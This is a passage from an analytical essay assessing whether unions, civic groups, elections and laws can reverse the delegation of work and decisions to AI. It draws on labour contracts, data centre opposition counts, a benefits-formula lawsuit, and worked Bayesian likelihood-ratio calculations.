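Hyundai still needed its workers badly, and they won a lot of money but much less on robots. The union values the deal at 40.84 million won (about $29,500) per member this year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects and to hire 500 technical workers (a little over 1% of the union's membership). It also agreed to further talks on employment when it introduces new businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). These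 promises fall short of the veto the union had claimed in January. Of the members who voted, 61.5% accepted the deal.

Hyundai's Korean union couldn't win a veto while people still built the cars, and it may have less leverage once robots do part of the job. But unions usually open by demanding more than they expect to get, and members may have preferred a large payment now to control over machines that were at least two years away. The negotiations just before Atlas reaches the Korean plants will be more informative. By then Hyundai will have tried the robots in Georgia, where the Korean union doesn't represent the workers.

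### Whether later contracts won more

If AI is already weakening unions, later contracts should contain fewer or weaker limits on AI. The evidence from Hollywood and the docks is mixed.

| Workers | Earlier contract | Later contract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | 2023: first AI protections | 2026: all kept, with notice of AI-training licences added | Small gain |
| Hollywood actors | 2023: consent rules for replicas, and bargaining over fully synthetic performers | 2026: stronger rules on both, and limits on replicas during strikes | Larger gain, partly vague |
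| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | 2018: no full automation, and partial automation only by agreement | 2024–2030: ban kept, staffing and penalties added, but an arbitrator can settle disputes | Mixed |

Hollywood's writers won their first AI protections in 2023 after a 148-day strike. In 2026 they kept all of them without striking, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. Studios must now also notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss payment, but it cannot refuse the licence or insist on being paid. These limits may reflect the writers' priorities more than weak bargaining power, since the union concentrated on rescuing its health fund and secured $280 million in new company contributions.

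The actors gained more. Studios could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking, but from July 2027 they will need consent. Actors who supply their own replicas previously had no guaranteed minimum fee and now get at least the day rate. The contract also tightens the rules on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that don't copy an identifiable person. Producers now say they don't intend to give one a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages above what an actor would have earned.

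The contract doesn't define that phrase, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes, so arbitrators will probably decide how much protection it gives. A digital replica can also count as human performance under this test, so a studio might satisfy the rule with a copy of a real actor who spent very little time on set. The actor would have agreed and been paid, but AI would still have done much of the performing.

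Both Hollywood contracts last four years instead of the usual three. Screen Daily reports that the studios had wanted five from the writers, and that 4,738 writers voted on the deal, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The lower turnout could mean that members were content or that they were less organised. Writers and actors cannot renegotiate until 2030, and studios may be able to do much more without them by then.

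The dock contracts are easier to compare because the full clauses are public. Under the ILA settlement (2018), employers could not introduce semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and worker protections. If talks failed, two representatives from each side and an outside adviser had 15 days to resolve the dispute. The settlement did not give an arbitrator power to impose a decision, so the union could apparently block the equipment by refusing to agree.

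Under the current contract, published by USMX, the port employers' alliance, unresolved disputes go to binding arbitration. Labor Notes, writing before the text was public, said the union had kept its existing protections, but this change gives employers a way around a union refusal. The union won substantial concessions in return, including a ban on remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and a requirement for at least one operator per newly installed yard crane when trucks and ships are being served at the same time. Under semi-automation, employers had been assigning several cranes to one person.

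The contract also has unusually strong enforcement. The union can demand an independent audit of any new technology, and a terminal operator that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day. An operator that saved $15,000 a day by breaking them could still profit, but the union may withhold labour if the operator refuses to acknowledge a violation. Researchers could measure enforcement by counting audits, violations found and cases where an employer removed the equipment or restored the staff.

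More AI clauses in a later contract don't necessarily mean that a union has become stronger. Employers give up little by promising not to use AI for work it can't yet do well, but the same promise means giving up much more once it can. The writers' renewal is therefore more impressive than its small additions suggest, because AI writes far better than it did in 2023.

### The Commonwealth Bank reversal

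Unions can also win without a strike. In 2025, a union challenge led Commonwealth Bank of Australia to withdraw 45 job cuts. The bank had claimed that its voice bot was reducing calls, but members told their union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank would not be open about its call volumes, so the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

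The bank then admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

The union's leverage came from what its members knew and from a tribunal that could hear the complaint. This leverage probably made the reversal faster and more public. But companies have also restored human staff without union pressure, and by the union's account this bot had not reduced the workload, so the bank may have had little reason to resist. The case still suggests a useful contract clause requiring employers to show the union their workload figures before they cut jobs because of AI.

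### Where unions' interests differ

Unions want different things from AI. Construction unions have often supported data centres because the projects employ electricians, pipefitters and other members for months or years. AI is more likely to replace call-centre staff or writers. Supporting a data centre serves a construction union's members well, but makes it harder for the wider labour movement to oppose the project.

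The split may matter less for delegating decisions to AI than for building data centres. An electricians' union has little reason to oppose a law requiring a caseworker to decide benefit claims, since its members would build the data centre either way. Researchers should record unions' positions on the two issues separately. If construction unions supported data centres but also backed limits on AI at work, the labour movement could still act together on the limits most relevant to gradual disempowerment. If they opposed those limits too, perhaps fearing that AI companies would build less, the division would be much more damaging.

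Within one union, the interests of current members, who vote on the contract, can also differ from those of people who would have been hired in ten years. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) points out that a port that protects everyone it now employs may still need fewer people as it becomes more efficient, so the workforce and the union could shrink over time. Layoff counts would miss this loss, so an indicator should include the number of positions as well as what happens to current staff.

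### Political power as a substitute

Unions can also lobby, campaign and turn out voters, and a vote counts the same however capable AI becomes. Optimists can therefore argue that unions will replace lost strike power with political power. The West Coast docks are a good test of this argument because the International Longshore and Warehouse Union had already given up much of its contractual power over automation there. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, the union agreed in 2008 to let employers automate terminals in return for better benefits. The contract bars it from interfering with labour-saving devices.

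Union pressure has greatly slowed automation at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, the Journal of Commerce (2026) reports. In 2019, protests disrupted Los Angeles harbour commission meetings about a permit for an automated terminal. People at both ports now say unofficially that a company needs the union's support before it asks for approval. The employers' association insists that political attempts to block or delay automation have failed. That is hard to believe of the ports, but it is true of the state government so far. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have banned automated port equipment from using the state's power grid. That autumn he also vetoed limits on using software to dismiss workers.

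West Coast dockworkers' political power made up for a weak contract, but it has not clearly replaced their power to strike. The ports worry that a labour dispute would send more cargo to other coasts, and the union's contract expires two weeks before the 2028 Olympics open in Los Angeles. Donald Trump's support for the East Coast dockworkers is similarly ambiguous evidence, because when he gave it in late 2024, their union had just closed the ports for three days and was threatening to do so again.

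Unions that cannot legally strike offer a cleaner test of whether workers can win protections without withholding their labor. New York bans strikes by public employees, yet in December 2024 the state enacted a law to stop its agencies from using AI to reduce employees' hours or duties. This is evidence that democratic backlash can check AI-driven disempowerment, although the agencies still depended on those employees every day.

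Researchers could compare public-sector unions in states that allow strikes with those in states that ban them, controlling for which party governs and how many workers belong to a union. If the two groups win and keep binding limits on AI about equally often, political power can do much of what strikes do. Researchers would then need to check whether this holds as agencies employ fewer people. Former members can still vote, but a union with few current members has less money from dues for campaigns and fewer people inside the agency who can report what work it has handed to AI.

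## What civic groups can still block or change

Most civic groups have never been able to call a strike, because their members seldom work for the company or agency they oppose. They therefore lose little leverage when AI replaces its staff. They rely on councils to refuse permits, judges to overturn decisions, and voters to replace officials or, in some places, decide a question themselves. They can also use public records laws to get documents from agencies. Groups can organise boycotts too, but these work mainly against companies that sell to the public. People claiming benefits can't switch to a rival office, and employers, not job applicants, buy hiring software.

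Opposition to data centres is the best-measured use of these powers. Most opponents object to water use, noise and power bills rather than to delegation to AI, but their campaigns show how much a local group can do against very rich companies.

### Why a building gives opponents leverage

Before a data centre can operate, its developer needs suitably zoned land, a power connection, often a large water supply, and the consent of local officials. Opponents can stop the project by blocking any one of these. If a project needed four independent approvals and had an 85% chance of getting each, it would get all four about 52% of the time.

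Local authorities and courts can stop data centres on grounds unrelated to AI. According to Mural (2026) in *Harvard scholar*, a utility authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted water and sewer services for data centres for a year, blocking one that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory were developing. In Prince William County, Virginia, supervisors voted 4–3 for Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centres. A judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper public notice, and an appeal court upheld that ruling in March 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks*. Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that the developers then pulled out.

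Disclosure can also help opponents stop a project. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a study for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, Gutierrez (2026) recounts how Google used a shell company to keep its name off a project in Franklin Township, Indiana, for nearly six months. A resident's public records request led a local broadcaster to identify Google, and angry crowds came to the next meetings. Google withdrew minutes before the council's vote. In Warrenton, Virginia, opponents of an Amazon data centre sued for public records and campaigned against the four council members who had approved it. All four lost their seats, the new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

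Civic groups' leverage over data centres depends on officials enforcing the rules. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre drew power from 59 gas turbines that had no permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

### How many places have restricted data centres

By September 2026, over 530 US counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centre construction, according to figures from Heatmap Pro, a market research service, cited in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Earlier in the year the same service had recorded just over 60, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. The 530 are only about 1.4% of the roughly 39,000 county, city and township governments in the US.

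Counts of local data center moratoriums differ a lot. Adhikari found 632 jurisdictions by searching local government meeting records (*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, 2026). The National League of Cities listed 76, including a few failed attempts, but its list is not exhaustive (Farmington Voice, *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*).

A restriction doesn't necessarily stop a data centre from being built. Guilford County, North Carolina, scheduled a hearing on a moratorium when it had no applications for data centres, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026). Most moratoriums last only six to 12 months. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 moratoriums up to April 2026, some of which apply to solar farms, wind farms or other projects. Of the 222, 148 were in force and 24 were still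 proposals. The other 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded.

Supporters of a moratorium can still get what they want after it ends. Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year pause with a ban on data centres larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that local governments elsewhere have rescinded or replaced moratoriums after developers sued. Researchers should therefore record what replaced each pause as well as when it ended.

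### What happens to contested projects

The first indicator for civic groups is their win rate:

win rate = projects stopped ÷ contested projects with a final outcome

About half of the data centre projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). In January the cancellation rate was roughly 40% for projects with sustained opposition, and opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres, according to Bisnow's *Playing Catch-Up*.

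Heatmap's rate doesn't divide the other half into projects that were delayed, moved or approved, and that breakdown could greatly change the opponents' measured success rate. If developers cancelled 50 of 100 contested projects, officials approved 20 and 30 were undecided, opponents would have won 50% of all the contests but 71% of the finished ones.

Opponents also look less successful when measured by planned investment. Heatmap counted at least $260 billion in cancelled investment in 2026, while roughly $1 trillion faced opposition. If the second figure covers only live projects, cancellations make up about 21% of the combined total. The largest projects may survive opposition more often, or their fights may take longer. Both totals are rough because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

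Different trackers also count different things. For 2025, Heatmap counted 25 cancellations, while the research group Data Center Watch counted at least 48 projects blocked or stalled, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* again combines blocked and delayed projects. Carbon Direct, now called Relae, includes only cases where opposition was a main cause and the project was explicitly for AI or would use at least 100 megawatts. *Data Center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports Relae's latest quarterly count as 16, up from seven a year earlier, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of the investment halted that quarter.

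| Tracker | Months of 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled after sustained opposition | – | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped because of opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

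Joined into one series, these rows show opposition collapsing in the spring and recovering in the summer, but much of the recovery could come from the change of tracker.

Even a consistent win rate would overstate what opponents achieved, because developers never build many of the data centres they announce. If 50% of contested projects were cancelled, but 30% of uncontested projects also failed for lack of power or money, opposition would explain only about 20 percentage points of the cancellation rate. A fair comparison would match contested and uncontested projects by size and access to power.

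Gutierrez's 46 stopped projects show how opponents usually win. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a formal vote, and 14 stalled. Officials formally refused seven and changed zoning rules to ban three, while developers withdrew and revised another three. (The categories add up to 47, so one project seems to have two labels.)

A developer that withdraws its application can sometimes reapply sooner than one that is refused. Google withdrew before the vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of a year. Supervisors in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, prevented this by refusing to let a developer withdraw and then rejecting its application. In San Marcos, Texas, a developer that had lost twice returned with stricter promises on water, and the council had to reject the project again.

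### Approvals over objection, and partial wins

Some projects go ahead despite strong opposition. The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats* reports that county officials in Memphis have let Musk's xAI keep running its computing centre over residents' protests. BRG's *NIMBY Opposition to Data Center Siting* notes that residents and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that they intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but Fortune reports that construction began weeks later. By October the developer had started a third building.

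In Utah, county officials approved Stratos, a planned campus nearly three times the size of Manhattan, over residents' objections. Many residents had paid $15 each to register comments against a transfer of water to the project. After the approval, but before construction started, the developer halved its plans, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). The campus would still be bigger than Manhattan, but a tracker that recorded only approvals and refusals would miss this gain for the opponents.

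A second indicator, concessions per campaign, divides the number of binding concessions by the number of campaigns, including those that lost. It would count gains such as the roughly $15 million in community benefits that St. Louis obtained in exchange for supporting a data centre. Offers should not count until they bind the developer. In Pinal County, Arizona, a developer offered to shrink its project by 80%, cap its use of fresh water and pay for energy infrastructure, but supervisors rejected the project 4–1, according to Holland & Hart, a law firm.

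### When a blocked project moves

Suppose three towns refuse the same data centre and a fourth accepts it. Opponents have won three contests out of four, but the country ends up with as much computing capacity as if nobody had objected, only later and perhaps at a higher price. To allow for this, researchers need to know how much of the blocked capacity developers rebuild:

national capacity lost = capacity blocked × (1 − share rebuilt elsewhere)

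If towns block 10 gigawatts of data center capacity, about what New York City uses at its peak, and developers build 90% of it elsewhere in the country, the national loss is one gigawatt.

Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* quotes Daniel Aldrich, a professor there, as saying that developers facing organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate", but he does not say how often this happens. CoStar reports that developers are concentrating on places that welcome them, such as Vernon in Southern California, and moving into rural areas. Rural land is also much cheaper, so opposition is only part of the reason.

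Project Blue in Arizona shows that a local win can be misleading. Gutierrez lists it among the cancellations, describing it as a project near Tucson. But TechRadar lists it as already underway in September 2026, when the surrounding county adopted a 120-day pause that did not apply to it.

The best national measure so far is how much data center construction begins. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to estimate that developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September. That was 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. They started another 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three buildings made up more than a third of that total, so a few large starts can change the apparent trend.

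Local wins have evidently not stopped national growth, though construction might have grown faster without them. Many cancelled projects would not have started building until later, so the cancellations may not reduce construction until 2027 or 2028. Developers should also find it harder to relocate projects as more places refuse them. Cleanview found that nine states, with 41% of planned US capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. If developers can no longer find willing places with enough electricity, the share of cancelled projects they rebuild elsewhere will fall. Researchers could measure that share by following each cancelled project's developer and intended customer for three years.

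Projects might also move to places less able to resist. Only two of Gutierrez's 46 sites were in the fifth of areas nationwide with the highest share of low-income residents, compared with about nine if the sites were evenly spread. This could mean that poorer communities lose more often, or that developers propose fewer projects there. Researchers would need the locations of all proposals to find out which.

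### Software already in use

An agency can often adopt software without rezoning land or holding a public hearing. It may buy a system under an existing contract, or a supplier may add AI to a program that staff already use. Civic groups then have to find out about the system and persuade someone to stop it when it is already in use.

A lawsuit in Idaho shows that civic groups can make a state disclose and replace a formula it uses to set benefits. In 2011 the state began using a new statistical formula, much simpler than modern AI, to set Medicaid care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many of their budgets fell sharply. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state argued that the formula was a trade secret, but the court ordered disclosure, and the claimants' side found serious flaws in the data behind it. In 2016 the court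 ruled that the state's method violated the claimants' right to due process. A settlement then required the state to develop a new tool, but did not return the whole calculation to people.

Disclosure came first in both Franklin Township and Idaho, where a court ordered it. The Franklin Township opponents needed only a name to rally a crowd, while the Idaho claimants needed the formula, the data and experts who could test them. Most people subject to welfare software have low incomes, and few can pay for such experts themselves.

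The third indicator is time to a decision, and delay affects the two settings differently. Digital Gateway took five years from proposal to withdrawal, and the Idaho ruling came about four years after the lawsuit began. Delay helps opponents of a proposed data centre because it can't operate during the dispute. Software already in use normally keeps running unless a judge orders a halt. Software that decides 10,000 claims a month would decide 480,000 during a four-year case, while the agency may be losing the staff who could take over the work.

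Civic groups have more power over software when a law requires an institution to seek approval for it more than once. San Diego's annual review of surveillance technology gave opponents of license plate readers a second chance to contest them at a vote. Groups have much less power over hiring software, because private employers rarely need public approval to use it and public records laws seldom apply to them.

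### Whether local power survives

Civic groups can also lose the powers they have used. The fourth indicator is the share of places that still hold such a power two years after using it. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduces local governments' zoning powers over data centres, while New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026, according to Mural. A court ruling that local governments never had the power would have the same effect as a law removing it. In Pima County, the Goldwater Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, has demanded that supervisors rescind their pause, which it says is illegal.

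An attempt to take away a local power suggests that the power was constraining developers, since they have little reason to fight a rule that doesn't hinder them. But if the attempt succeeds, civic groups' past wins are a poor guide to future ones. Researchers should therefore record failed and successful attempts separately.

### Two readings of the record

Optimists can reasonably treat the data centre campaigns as early proof that backlash works. People organised against a new industry within months and stopped projects backed by some of the world's largest companies. Data Center Watch estimates that there are 843 opposition groups, according to Tom's Hardware. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that governments increasingly restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. Microsoft listed community opposition and local moratoriums as operational risks in a securities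 filing, according to GlobeSt (2026).

Pessimists can accept all of this and still argue that civic groups are succeeding only in blocking new data centres, the one point where AI still needs local consent. Once a data centre opens, its neighbours have no say over which jobs or decisions its computers take on. Cleanview estimates that US data centres with 65 gigawatts of capacity are already operating and that developers are building another 58. Even if a council refuses a new data centre, the local benefits office can use a program that runs in another state.

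The pessimists' reading fits the evidence on delegation better, because campaigns against software have been slower and have depended on courts or unusual local laws. But the optimists could still be right if the data centre fights limit delegation indirectly. Those fights have given thousands of people practice in reading contracts, requesting records and filling council chambers, which may help them in later campaigns against software. Researchers could follow a random sample of the 843 groups for several years and record how many go on to challenge AI in schools, benefits offices or policing, and how often they win. They could also count the councils that start requiring a public vote before an agency automates a decision, which would give civic groups some of the power over software that they already have over buildings.

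## Reading the indicators together

The data centre fights alone would suggest that backlash is working, while the lawsuits over benefits software alone might suggest that it usually comes too late. Researchers need to write down what each hypothesis predicts before the data arrive so that they can weigh such results against each other.

| Indicator | What researchers measure | If backlash works | If backlash fails | When data arrive |
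|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | Share who know of a delegated function, corrected for guessing | Rises while staff can still do the work | Stays flat, or rises only after scandals | Yearly, with a trend after about three years |
| Electoral pressure | Share naming AI, unprompted, as their top voting issue | Rises, and winners act on delegation | Stays low, or rises and winners do little | At each election |
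| Legislative response | Laws reserving a function for people | Pass over company objections and stay in force | Fail, lapse or require only paperwork | Two to six years |
| Lasting reversals | Functions people still perform two years after a switch-off | Include systems that performed well | Are rare, or involve only bad systems | Two to four years after each attempt |
| Fallback capacity | Time and staff needed to restore a function | Stay steady or improve | Worsen every year | Within months of a first drill |
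| Union leverage | Output during strikes, and renewal of AI clauses | Clauses survive once AI can do the work | Clauses weaken at renewal | Each contract round |
| Civic groups' power | Wins against software in use, and local powers kept | Groups win and keep their powers | Groups win only against buildings, or lose their powers | One to five years |

The data available soonest are mostly the least informative. Pollsters can measure concern about AI every month, but both sides expect it to grow, so an increase wouldn't show which side is right. A lasting reversal is much better evidence but takes at least two years to confirm. Switch-off drills are the main exception, because an agency can hold one within months and a failed drill shows that a reversal would be hard whatever voters wanted. A successful drill, though, doesn't show that voters could force a reversal.

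### Multiplying the ratios

If the results are independent, researchers can multiply the likelihood ratios for each one (the probability of the result if backlash works, divided by its probability if backlash fails). The ratios below are illustrative, and the calculation starts from even odds.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Running odds | Chance that backlash works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 50% |
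| Electoral pressure | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Legislative response | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| Lasting reversals | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Union leverage | 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% |

The four pieces of evidence have moved the estimate by only five percentage points, partly because each one is weak. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines more than 200 indicators to estimate whether various systems are conscious, treats a ratio of 1.5 as weak support, 3 as moderate and 8 as strong. None of the four ratios here reaches moderate in either direction. Multiplying them in a different order would not change the final estimate, but leaving some out could. A researcher who stopped after the legislative evidence, for example, would report 75%.

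The total also depends heavily on how strongly each observation is judged to favour an explanation. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives an invented example about how an authoritarian leader came to power. Two readers agree that nine of 12 observations favour one explanation and three favour its rival. One reader judges most observations to be five times as likely under the explanation they support, and a secret memo 50 times as likely. The other reader uses 1.5 and 2. For the first reader, the combined evidence is 156,250 times as likely under the leading explanation as under its rival. For the second, it is about 15 times as likely.

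López and his co-authors suggest counting how many observations favour each side, without rating their strength. Their method compares the probability of that count if most of the available evidence favoured one explanation with its probability if most favoured the other. The example gives a ratio of about 21, or 2.7 on the assumption most favourable to the rival explanation. Two of the four indicators above favour backlash and two count against it, so the first version of the method gives a ratio of exactly 1. The rise from 50% to 55% therefore comes entirely from judgements about the indicators' strength.

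Counting can also mislead, because some evidence is easier to find. In the same example, a search only 1% more likely to turn up favourable observations would lower the ratio from 21 to 20, the threshold López and colleagues use for strong evidence. A record of reversals that leaves out failed attempts is probably biased by much more than that.

### When one election counts twice

The same election can produce both electoral pressure and a legislative response, so it is a mistake to count them as independent evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* illustrates this mistake with a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A different newspaper would help only a little if both relied on the same news agency.

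The second ratio should measure what the law adds once researchers already know the election result. These invented probabilities show the difference.

| Observation | If backlash works | If backlash fails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong electoral pressure | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A binding law, ignoring the election | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| A binding law, given strong electoral pressure | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |

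After an election like that, legislators have a fair chance of passing something even if backlash will eventually fail, so the law is less informative. The election and the law together have a ratio of 1.5 × 1.4, or 2.1, rather than the 3 that comes from multiplying their separate ratios. This lowers the total ratio, which also includes reversals and unions, from 1.2 to 0.84. The chance that backlash works falls from 55% to 46%, so the evidence now points slightly toward failure.

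*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on estimating probabilities with language models, gives a formula for how strongly a hidden common cause links two signs under a single hypothesis:

covariance = β(1 − β)(2θ₁ − 1)(2θ₂ − 1)

Here β is the chance that the cause is present, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that each sign appears when the cause is present. When the cause is absent, the chances are 1 − θ₁ and 1 − θ₂. If β is 0.5 and both θs are 0.8, each sign appears half the time. Independent signs would appear together 25% of the time, but these appear together 34% of the time because their covariance adds 0.09, so anyone who treats the second sign as fresh evidence will be overconfident.

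Even a weak correlation between observations can matter. When López and colleagues allowed a correlation of 0.02 between any two of their 12 observations, the ratio fell from 21 to about 14. At a correlation of 0.30, it fell to 2.2.

Negative results can share a cause too. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the economy, the state and culture lose their ties to people together, because companies and governments can use influence over one to change the others. If employers need fewer staff, for example, that could both weaken unions and make reversals harder. Counting those two results as independent evidence would make pessimists overconfident.

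The simplest remedy is to group results by cause and give each group one ratio. Researchers can also look for places where the shared cause is missing. For example, similar laws passed in states without an election that year would add more evidence.

### Patterns that a total hides

The four ratios multiply to 1.2 no matter which ratio belongs to which indicator. In one country, angry voters might get laws passed while AI systems keep every function they have taken over. In another, voters and legislators might do little, but unions keep their leverage and people take functions back. Both countries could end up at 55%, although people are regaining control only in the second.

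A complete calculation would avoid this by giving every combination of results its own probability. But with seven indicators and two possible results for each, there are 128 combinations, too many for anyone to estimate sensibly. Three of them are worth judging separately.

One combination of indicators is high public concern with no binding law. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described federal efforts on AI safety as having so far "yielded no wins". Almost all of the 350 foreign policy specialists in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* also agreed that governments were failing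 to keep pace with AI.

Legislators normally respond slowly, so how long this pattern lasts matters more than whether it appears. Suppose the chance of seeing two years of high concern without a binding law is 70% if backlash works and 90% if it fails. Seeing those two years would lower a 50% estimate that backlash works only to 44%. If the chances of seeing six such years were 20% and 80%, seeing them would lower the same 50% estimate to 20%. The evidence against backlash is also stronger if a popular bill setting a specific limit died after companies lobbied against it than if nobody had drafted one.

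Laws that lead to no reversals are harder to interpret. A law may apply only to new systems, or agencies may comply by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. Kulveit and his co-authors expect more evasion when a limit sacrifices more value, since companies will have more to gain by delegating authority to AI despite the law. But a law can also succeed without any reversals, by preventing new delegation. Researchers could compare new uses of AI in functions the law covers with those in similar functions it doesn't. The law is working if adoption slows only where it applies, and is probably symbolic if adoption continues equally fast in both.

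When reversals happen only where AI performed badly, the public is acting as quality control. That is useful, but a supplier can stop the reversals by fixing the errors. Many more reversals of this kind would therefore add little evidence that democratic backlash can check AI-driven disempowerment.

### Whether backlash arrives in time

Backlash can succeed at every step and still come too late. The comparison needs only a subtraction:

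margin = years until the staff are gone − years to notice, organise, legislate and implement

Both periods start when an institution hands over the function. If people take one year to notice, one to organise, two to legislate and two to implement the legislation, they are ready to take the function back after six years. If the staff who could perform it are gone after four years, the backlash comes two years too late. The other rows use different assumptions.

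| Case | Notice + organise + decide + implement | Staff gone after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 years | 4 years | 2 years late |
| No visible failure, so people notice later | 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 years | 4 years | 4 years late |
| Union contract instead of a law | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 years | 4 years | 6 months early |
| Annual public review already required | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3 years | 4 years | 1 year early |
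| Agency must keep trained staff | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 years | 8 years | 2 years early |
| Agency replaces staff faster | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 years | 2 years | 4 years late |

Better awareness would not be enough in the starting case, because the response would take five years even if people noticed the handover immediately. Keeping the staff would help more, and legislators might agree on a temporary freeze on dismissals faster than on a permanent law. But if staff left at a steady rate over four years, a freeze at the end of the third year would save only a quarter of them, and switching off the AI system would then leave the service with a long backlog.

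Backlash can also arrive in time when the average response takes longer than the staff typically last. Suppose the response is equally likely to take three, six or nine years, and the staff are equally likely to last two, four or eight. The response takes six years on average and the staff last less than five, but backlash arrives in time in three of the nine combinations. A country with many separate agencies would probably save some functions and lose others.

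Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to change the answer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for a somewhat different milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. That date assumes the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

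Suppose an office loses its last experienced staff three years after AI can do all their work, and a backlash that began at the end of 2026 takes six years to have an effect. If AI can do the work by the end of 2027, the staff are gone by the end of 2030, two years before the backlash has an effect. If AI reaches that level in 2050, the backlash has an effect about two decades before the staff are gone.

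The slow case is probably too reassuring. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May 2026, and before the survey closed, a new model had nearly reached their year-end forecast for one software benchmark. An agency can also replace caseworkers with much narrower software, decades before AI can do every office job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives AI that can replace human researchers a less than even chance of arriving in 2027, but argues that a plan should work whether AI develops quickly or slowly. For backlash, this favours measures that help in both cases, such as keeping trained staff.

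The political half of the comparison may be even less reliable than the technical half. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo 2026) finds that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities have done much worse at forecasting politics. In one well-known set of predictions for 2026, the technical forecasts held up but most of the political ones did not. The six years in the starting case could easily be three or twelve.

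### Measures that officials can game

Once officials know which indicators matter, they can improve the numbers without giving people more control. An agency could tell staff to override the AI system on trivial cases, or retire obsolete software and report it as a reversal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists distorted and lagging measurements among the ways it can fail. The public relies partly on published indicators to sense what is happening, so an agency that falsifies them can prevent a response without defeating anyone politically.

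The best protection against gaming is to choose measures that are hard to score well on without doing what the public wants. An agency can raise its override rate with a memo, but it needs enough trained people to pass a month-long drill on dates it doesn't know in advance. Even if it hires them only to pass the drill, it will have the trained people the drill was meant to ensure.

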